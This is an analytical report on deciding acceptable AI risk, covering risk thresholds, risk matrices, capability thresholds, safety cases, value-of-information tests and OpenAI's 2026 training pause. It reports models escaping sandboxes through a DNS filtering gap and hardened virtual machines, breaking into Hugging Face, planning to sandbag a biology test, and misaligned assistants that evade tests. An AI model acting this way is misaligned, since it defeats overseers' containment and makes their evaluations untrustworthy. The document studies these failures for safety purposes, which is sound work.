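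A developer can apply Nordhaus's earthquake test by calculating its table with and without the extinction term. If the choice changes, the developer should ask whoever proposed the term to explain, step by step, how this release would make extinction more likely, and to give the evidence for each step. If the only support for "two in a billion" is that nobody can rule it out, the estimate is no better supported than the claim made by the stranger asking for a wallet.

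## Setting limits on acceptable risk

When a developer compares options by expected value, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants usually set a limit instead, rule out every option whose risk exceeds it, and compare only what remains. A risk threshold is a limit of this kind that specifies a size of harm and the highest acceptable probability of that harm.

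Suppose the developer in the release example may not choose any option with more than a 1% chance per year of doing over $1 billion of harm. There is a 20% chance that uplift is high, in which case open release would do $2 billion of harm, so the limit excludes it. The limit allows release with safeguards, which would do at most $440 million of harm and has the highest expected value of the remaining options.

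The result changes if the regulator keeps the 1% and lowers the amount of harm.

| No more than a 1% chance of harm above | Options still allowed | Best of these | Expected value ($m) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| $1 billion | Safeguards, limited release, withholding | Safeguards | 244 |
| $400 million | Limited release, withholding | Limited release | 130 |
| $90 million | Withholding | Withholding | 0 |

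A $400 million limit leaves society 114 worse off on average than the $1 billion limit. A $90 million limit rules out every option except withholding, which is worse than limited release at both levels of uplift. Everyone's beliefs about the model are the same in all three rows.

A limit also makes small errors matter more. With a $400 million limit, release with safeguards would be excluded if its harm were $401 million but allowed if it were $399 million, even though this difference changes the option's expected value by less than half a million dollars.

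The release table is too coarse to apply such a limit properly, because each harm figure is an average. Even with safeguards, some high-uplift years would be much worse than $440 million. If more than one in twenty of them passed $1 billion, the overall chance of such a year would be above 1% (20% × 5%), and the $1 billion limit would exclude release with safeguards too. To check this, the developer needs the extreme end of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, where there is the least data.

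A limit of $1 billion does not change the choice of a developer acting for society, which would reject open release anyway. The developer that bears only 5% of the harm prefers open release because it bears so little, but the limit forces it to use safeguards even though its aims have not changed.

### Limits in older industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects examples of risk limits from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

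The British nuclear industry uses two limits to divide risks into three bands. A risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The framework originated in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and other countries and industries have since adopted it.

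ALARP can require a safety measure that a comparison of expected values would reject. In the release example, stricter filters would cost another 40 and remove another 30 of expected harm, so a developer maximising expected value would leave them out. Suppose the release fell in the middle band and "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, a factor invented for this example. The developer would then have to add the filters, because 40 is less than three times 30. Critics complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague and encourages harmful caution. The advantage of the test is that whoever creates the risk has to justify leaving out a safety measure.

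For accidents that can kill many people at once, regulators often draw a limit on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often accidents kill at least that many people. One possible limit is 0.01/N accidents a year with N or more deaths. Accidents with ten or more deaths may then occur at most once in 1,000 years, those with 100 or more once in 10,000 years, and those with 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. A plant fails to meet the limit if its curve goes above the line anywhere.

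This rule can reject the safer of two plants. Suppose one plant can have accidents that kill exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 people, each as often as the line allows. It passes, with an average of 0.028 deaths a year. A second plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people once in 70,000 years. It fails, although it averages half as many deaths. Someone who thinks one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with ten deaths each might accept this result, but the line alone doesn't justify it.

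Regulators also disagree about where to set the limit. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, anything below one in a million is acceptable, while under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, anything above one in a billion is unacceptable. A risk of one in 10 million would therefore be acceptable under the British limit but a hundred times too high under the Swiss one. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits.

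The level of a limit means little until the regulator says which risks it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. A limit on AI risk could similarly apply to each model or to all of a developer's models combined. If the limit for each model is a 1% chance of a billion-dollar loss, a developer could release ten models that each carry that risk independently. Every release would meet the limit, but the chance of at least one such loss would be 9.6%.

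### Risk matrices

Organisations that can't estimate probabilities precisely often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and managers deal with the highest-rated risks first.

Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. Suppose a matrix rates a risk high if its probability is above 50% and its damage is above $500 million, low if both are below those thresholds, and medium otherwise.

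- A 70% chance of losing $50 million is medium. The expected loss is $35 million.
- A 40% chance of losing $350 million is low. The expected loss is $140 million.

A manager who follows the matrix will deal with the smaller risk first. Aversion to large losses doesn't justify this ranking, because the risk with the lower rating also has the larger possible loss.

Cox showed that this can happen systematically. In both examples, the probability plus the damage as a share of $1 billion equals 75%. If all of an organisation's risks fit that pattern, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, and the manager would do better by tossing a coin. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which arise when frequent problems tend to be small and rare ones large. This relationship is common.

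This happens because risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the cells are rectangles. When the curve passes through a cell, all the risks in that cell get the same rating, whether they are above or below the curve.

Finer bands reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, like the ones Wisakanto and colleagues use for AI. An 11% chance of losing $11 million and a 9% chance of losing $90 million fall in the same severity band, but the first falls in a higher likelihood band. The first risk therefore gets the higher rating, although the second has nearly seven times the expected loss. A matrix can still separate a likely catastrophe from an unlikely nuisance, but it is a poor way to decide whether a risk is just above or just below a limit.

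### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they must take certain precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

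Capability thresholds are popular because a developer can test a model's abilities much more easily than it can estimate the harm they will cause. But ability is only a proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. A threshold chosen this way may be needlessly strict. Thresholds for different dangers may also unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk.

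They therefore recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. In the release example, the developer would start from the limit of a 1% chance of harm above $1 billion. Open release does that much harm only if uplift is high, so the developer can publish the model only if the chance of high uplift is 1% or less. A risk model must then connect this chance to a test score. Suppose experts put the chance of high uplift at 0.5% for a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, 1% for one that solves 50%, and 20% for one that solves 80%. The capability threshold for open release is then a score of 50%, and any model that scores higher needs safeguards.

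After that, staff only have to run the test before every release, not estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss. But any mistake in the experts' estimates carries over into the threshold. If a model that solves half the tasks really has a 3% chance of high uplift, models just under the threshold will exceed the risk limit without anyone noticing.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for writing down a risk limit. A company that chooses its limit in advance can't look at an inconvenient estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A limit expressed in deaths or dollars lets the company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. It also leaves engineers free to find the cheapest way of meeting it. But because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company whose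 estimate exceeds the limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, examined companies' published cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They found that the thresholds were yes-or-no cut-offs with hardly any probabilities, and that many relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Some companies used numbers. The start-up Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, which specifies the severity needed for a risk threshold but not the probability. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI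 later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

They propose calculating risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects, and updating the probabilities as evidence arrives. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that a model writes convincing phishing messages and a 30% chance that email defences fall behind. The chance of a billion-dollar loss is 5% if both happen, 0.5% if the messages are convincing but the defences keep up, and 0.1% if the messages are not convincing. The total chance of such a loss is 1.15%, which is over the 1% limit. If new evidence lowers the chance that defences fall behind to 20%, the total falls to 0.88%, which is within the limit. A capability test would have missed this change because the model's ability stayed the same.

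The network shows that the answer depends on email defences, so the developer knows to investigate those next. It does not make the inputs more accurate, so if the 5% is an expert's guess, nobody can confidently tell 1.15% from 0.88%.

### Acceptance rules in law and in company frameworks

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must explain how it will decide whether each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from such models, is acceptable. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers, normally based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It can add estimates of probability and harm. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards work less well than expected. The company may go ahead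 with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then assess the risks again.

The Code requires each company to have a rule for accepting risk but lets the company choose how much risk to accept. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

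*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that the company will accept. The companies' thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that were not defined in measurable terms.

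The scores have limits. They measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and the researchers work for SaferAI, which advocates quantitative risk management and helped develop the standard on which the criteria are based. Several companies have also changed their policies since December 2025. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting practices already in use.

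A company with no stated risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't see what that level is or whether it has risen.

### Safety cases and outside reviews

Companies increasingly justify their decisions with a written argument instead of a single number, and the most demanding kind of argument is the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

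In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company controls models from training to release. A model moves from isolated research to use by OpenAI staff and then to public release, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before each move, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

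OpenAI treats letting staff use a new model as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The tests before this step include replaying records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves. Outside organisations also test the most capable models before public release.

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, on eight claims. One is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

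Verbal ratings like these are hard to compare with a limit. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5%, "somewhat likely" means 60%, and every case that Anthropic fails to prevent ends in catastrophe. The risk is then 2% (5% × the 40% chance that prevention fails). If the same words mean 1% and 70%, which also fits the wording, the risk is 0.3%. A limit of 1% would rule out the first risk and allow the second.

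The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons too, after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. A safety argument that relied on those filters would have been wrong for those eleven months without anyone noticing.

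Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting its evidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's previous report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from models that automate AI research.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the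 public evidence suggested.

These two judgements are compatible, just as a reviewer can think a bridge will probably hold while finding that the engineer's calculations don't prove it. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause the harm, that conclusion will stop being true as they improve, and the argument will have to rely on better safeguards instead.

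In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So a company and its reviewers may be unsure whether a model has crossed even a capability threshold, which is supposed to be the easier kind to check.

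### Benefits, proof and incentives

Limits on harm do not account for benefits. The $400 million limit would exclude release with safeguards even if that release were worth ten times as much to its users. Withholding also adds no harm under such a limit, even if it leaves hospitals without a tool that would have found the flaws in their systems.

Regulators can account for benefits when they set the limit. The US nuclear regulator compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit the aviation industry produces for each death, and used that ratio to set limits for ships. The limit then includes a rough cost-benefit analysis, done once and in advance. Including benefits in this way would be harder for AI, because the maritime method measures them by company revenue, which leaves out most of the value of a scientific discovery.

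Another reply is that saving programmers time is no reason for hospital patients to accept the danger. This fairness argument supports a limit on the risk to each person, like the British nuclear limit. It gives much less support to a limit on total damage, because that limit could still allow a small group to bear nearly all the damage.

Low risks are also hard to prove by experience alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1% takes about 300 years without an accident. Showing the same for the aviation limit would take three billion flight hours without one. Aircraft engineers instead test parts separately and combine the results. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash is one in a billion per hour. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent.

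AI developers have less reason to assume that. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and now combines isolation with alignment training, blocking filters and monitoring. Four layers are better than one, but a model clever enough to escape isolation may also be better at avoiding the monitors.

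Defenders of limits can answer that the first limit doesn't have to be as strict as one in a billion. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are often above 1%, so even a crude limit would constrain developers, and a developer can get useful evidence about risks of that size. For example, if 3,000 realistic attacks on a safeguard all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. But real attackers may use methods the testers didn't think of.

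When the evidence is inconclusive about whether a risk is below the limit, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A strict limit will stop almost every powerful model if developers must show that the risk is low enough, but almost none if regulators must show that it is too high. A law that sets a numerical limit therefore also needs to assign the burden of proof, which matters more than the number.

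The last objection is that companies choose their own limits and estimate their own risks. OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations that its leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports. Such changes can be justified, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

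In the release example, the developer that bears 5% of the harm would gain $43 million by publishing openly instead of using safeguards. To get past the $1 billion limit, it only has to report that the chance of high uplift is 1% instead of 20%. A $1 million fine would not deter it. Under SB 53, it could avoid the fine by promising less in its framework, since the fine is for breaking the company's own commitments.

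Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different assessors different steps of the risk model, so that nobody can easily steer the total estimate. Companies have also begun to allow outside reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but it removed nothing from it. For the November review, METR had extensive private data. Anthropic's control covered only non-public information, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had used it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest.

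Outside assessors make it harder for a company to understate a risk, but they don't decide how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set that limit. Regulators would need enough expertise to check companies' estimates, and perhaps to make their own.

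## Deciding whether to test, wait or act now

A developer that can't tell whether its model exceeds a limit can look for more evidence before choosing. Evidence takes money and time to get, so the developer needs to know how much having it first can be expected to improve the decision. This expected improvement is called the value of information.

### What perfect knowledge is worth

In the release example, with a 20% chance of high uplift, the developer's best choice is release with safeguards, which has an expected value of $244 million. If the developer could learn the true level of uplift before choosing, it would publish openly if uplift were low and get $350 million, or choose limited release if uplift were high and get $50 million. The expected value would then be 0.8 × 350 + 0.2 × 50 = $290 million, so perfect knowledge of uplift is worth 290 − 244 = $46 million.

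No real test can be worth more than that, so the developer should turn down a $50 million testing programme however good it is. The figure is small because safeguards already work fairly well in both states. If the developer had no working safeguards, its best choice without evidence would be limited release, worth 130, and perfect knowledge would be worth 160.

The developer that bears only 5% of the harm has much less reason to investigate. It prefers open release and would switch to safeguards only if it learned that uplift is high, in which case switching would gain it $18 million. The probability of high uplift is 0.2, so perfect knowledge is worth just $3.6 million to it (0.2 × $18 million).

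### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests flag some safe models and clear some dangerous ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance of high uplift after a model has been flagged:

P(high | flag) = P(flag | high) × P(high) / P(flag).

Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 200 are dangerous (high uplift) and 800 are safe (low uplift). A test that detects 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones will flag 180 dangerous models and 160 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 53% chance (180/340) of being dangerous. The test will clear 20 dangerous models and 640 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 3% chance (20/660) of being dangerous.

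Safeguards are the best option whenever that chance is between 1.3% and 54.5%, and it stays in that range after either test result. Although the test is right 82% of the time, it has no value for this decision because the developer will choose safeguards either way.

| Dangerous models detected | Safe models cleared | Chance of high uplift if flagged | Chance of high uplift if cleared | Value of the test |
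|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 3.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 69% | 2.7% | $12.6m |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 12.2% | $0.6m |

The second test flags 180 dangerous models and only 80 safe ones, so a flag raises the chance of high uplift to 180/260, or 69%. At that probability, limited release is worth $81 million and safeguards are worth $32 million. The developer therefore gains about $48.5 million by switching to limited release after a flag. It has a 26% chance of seeing one, so the test is worth $12.6 million.

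If detection then falls to 50%, the test flags 100 dangerous models and 80 safe ones. A flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 56%, barely above the threshold for switching. Switching after a flag gains $3.3 million on average, and the chance of a flag is 18%, so the test is worth $0.6 million. Below 48% detection, it is worth nothing.

In all three cases the developer uses safeguards after a clear result. At the false-alarm rate in the last two rows, a test would have to detect more than 95% of dangerous models for a clear result to justify open release.

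Testing can also delay the release. Suppose benefits and harms build up evenly over the year and a test takes three months. Withholding the model for those three months would lose 61, a quarter of 244, which is more than perfect knowledge is worth. Limited release during the test would lose only 28.5, and perfect knowledge would be worth 34.5 over the remaining nine months, so a perfect test would barely be worth the delay. If the developer can release with safeguards immediately and change course after the result, nothing is lost to delay.

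OpenAI did something similar with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that preliminary evidence in August suggested the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company immediately applied its strictest security to work with Astra and kept testing. By September 1, it had concluded from further evaluations that the model met the threshold.

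### Models that recognise tests

Detection could fall from 90% to 50% because the model behaves differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A model might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In one case from the paper, Claude 3.7 had information that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers, but it then gave the correct ones.

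If a model can sandbag, it may score low on a test even though it has the ability being tested, so only a high score is reliable evidence of whether it has that ability.

Kovařík and colleagues work through the case of an AI coding assistant that might be misaligned and want to insert security flaws. The company thinks the chance of this is 50%. It runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if every test is clean, and then uses it 10,000 times. How much the tests reveal depends on what the assistant can recognise:

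- If a misaligned assistant inserts flaws at random in 1% of tasks, it has almost no chance of passing. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.
- If it always recognises a test, it behaves well until deployment. A clean result is then no evidence at all, and the chance of misalignment stays at 50%.
- If it can't tell tests from real work, and gains only from inserting flaws after deployment, its best strategy is to insert one in about 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing and will insert about ten flaws in use. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 27%.

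A mixed case, in which some real tasks contain a detail that no test could include, such as news from after the testing ended, is harder to guard against. A misaligned assistant can insert flaws only when it sees such a detail and behave well everywhere else. It would then pass every test, so more tests of the same kind would not reveal the misalignment.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating these simple models as descriptions of reality. Some critics expect that developers will make tests indistinguishable from real use, or that tools for examining an AI's internal workings will expose deception. Others want to postpone the problem until there is more evidence of it. Kovařík and colleagues reply that a scheming AI might go undetected and that solutions take time to develop. Their reply to those who would postpone seems right, since a scheming AI would hide the evidence and its absence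 therefore means little.

Relying on a test that is worse than it seems can do more harm than having no test. Suppose the developer in the release example believes that its test detects 98% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. A clear result would seem to lower the chance of high uplift to 0.6%, so the developer would publish openly, and it would value the test at about $23 million. If sandbagging has cut detection to 50%, the true chance after a clear result is 12%, and following the test lowers expected value by $135 million compared with ignoring it. A developer should therefore check a test on models whose abilities it already knows, including some trained to hide them.

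### Whether models look for safety evidence

AI agents may themselves have to decide whether to run a check before acting. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models this choice in September 2026. Each scenario put the model in charge of deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. The model could inspect safety evidence or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling scored zero. Inspecting deducted between 0 and 60 points, except in one condition, where it triggered a mandatory review.

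When a named safety report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. The severity of the possible problem made a large difference. For o3, inspection rose from 15% when the problem was negligible to 89% when it was severe. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points.

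That is odd for models that nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value. If every problem led to a failure, inspection would save 150 points times the chance of a problem, or 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 points at 70%. A model that maximised points would therefore inspect at costs of 0 and 10, but not 30 or 60, when the chance was 10%, and at all four numerical costs when it was 70%. A negligible problem presumably wouldn't cause a failure, so it is reasonable to consider severity, but that doesn't explain why probability mattered so little.

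In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and created no further duties. When inspecting meant giving up 60 points, the rates fell to between 18% for o3 and 72% for Opus 4.8. These rates are not typical, because Tafveez chose some of the scenarios after the models had often skipped inspection in them. Still, a company that wants its agents to inspect first would do better to make inspection free or compulsory than to rely on the agents' stated reasoning.

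### Keeping options open

Only some choices let the developer use evidence that arrives later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, worked out the value of keeping that ability. A standard example is a government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but it can't restore the valley once the dam is built. Replacing the uncertain future with its average biases the decision towards building, because the average leaves out the benefit of being able to act on what the government learns later. Economists call this benefit option value.

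The release example shows this over two years. Suppose the chance of high uplift is only 1%, and each year has the same benefits and harms as in the original table. Open release is then worth 330.5 a year, and release with safeguards is worth 325.7. Nobody can recall a published model, so open release commits the developer for both years.

If the developer will learn nothing in the first year, it should publish openly, because that gives a total of 661, compared with 656.2 for using safeguards first and publishing a year later.

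Now suppose the first year reveals the level of uplift. A developer that started with safeguards can then publish openly if uplift is low, or move to limited release if it is high. Its second year is worth 0.99 × 350 + 0.01 × 50 = 347, for a total of 672.7. A developer that published openly also learns the level of uplift but can't act on it, so safeguards are now the better first step by 11.7.

The prospect of learning more lowers the threshold at which safeguards become the better first step from a 1.3% chance of high uplift to about 0.6%. Even if the evidence might not arrive, using safeguards first is better at a 1% chance of high uplift, provided there is at least a 29% chance of learning during the year whether uplift is high.

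Delaying a model's release can also cause irreversible losses. If criminals attack a hospital through a flaw that the model would have found first, releasing the model next year won't undo the attack. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports whichever option leaves more useful choices open, which isn't always the more cautious one.

### A model of slow adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes productivity grow faster in each sector that adopts it, but it may also cause a disaster that damages those sectors, some of which can't switch back to the old technology. Nobody knows at the start whether the danger is real, but people become more confident that it isn't as time passes without a disaster.

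For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster each year. After one year without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 15%, and after five such years it falls to 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence in the technology's safety grows.

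They also find that a technology with faster growth should be adopted more slowly, provided the damage is proportional to the productivity gains. Faster growth makes the future larger relative to the present, so society gives up comparatively little by waiting to learn whether that future is at risk. This is surprising because faster growth seems to increase the loss from waiting. Firms that don't bear all the damage will adopt too quickly, and a single rule for all sectors generally won't fully correct this.

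The result would weaken or reverse under other assumptions. If the damage were fixed in size, faster growth would add benefits without adding harm. If every sector could switch back at once, there would be less reason to delay adoption. Most importantly, if people learned about the danger only by using the technology, slow adoption would slow that learning. The model also leaves out competition between countries, one of which might adopt the technology while another waits.

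### The case against waiting

Waiting delays benefits, and some benefits are valuable only for a short time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage while they can use AI to find and fix security flaws before strong attack capabilities become widely available. A year's delay could use up most of that period. OpenAI sells such tools, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the thousands of flaws Anthropic found through Project Glasswing support it.

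A developer that waits may also gain little if its rivals continue. When OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint pause with other companies, but Siddiqui (2026) thought it might be hard to agree on one, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Donald Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

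Rivals sometimes pause too. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had paused non-essential training by late September, after its own models escaped from test environments.

Some evidence can be gathered only when people use a model. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying cases from internal use in which a model had taken misaligned actions. It would not have had these cases without that use. The new system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. A limited release can provide such evidence at less risk than a full one, though a release to vetted security firms won't reveal much about how criminals would behave.

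A delay can also become permanent. A regulator that required accident records as proof of low risk before allowing a release would never get them, because a developer can't collect such records without releasing something. Bostrom's delay model gives an optimal length for a pause, but he warns that a real pause might not end on time. A pause therefore needs a stated end condition that the developer could meet.

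### The evidence dilemma

These objections concern waiting to release a model, but governments can also wait to restrict one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on weak evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared, or make protection impossible if AI abilities improve suddenly.

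The dilemma is less severe when a precaution is cheap and easy to reverse. Monitoring can be switched off if it proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been published. This is a reason to require monitoring on weaker evidence than a ban. It doesn't justify every early measure, because laws can be hard to repeal and a ban can put firms out of business permanently.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

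On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Five days earlier, an AI agent in a training run had reached the internet, although it was supposed to search only an offline copy of the web. After failing to reach a search engine directly, the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and sent questions to a public chatbot through that gap.

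OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. During the pause, it strengthened isolation and monitoring. These measures used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the September escape showed those improvements were insufficient.

OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, raising an alarm within 15 minutes that reached human reviewers three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused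 RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running, which limited the disruption. Even so, OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

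OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its own containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine whatever runs inside them), new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had by then resumed training, and that it disclosed a flaw in widely used software.

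Training now takes place without internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, because the model had tried to escape even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

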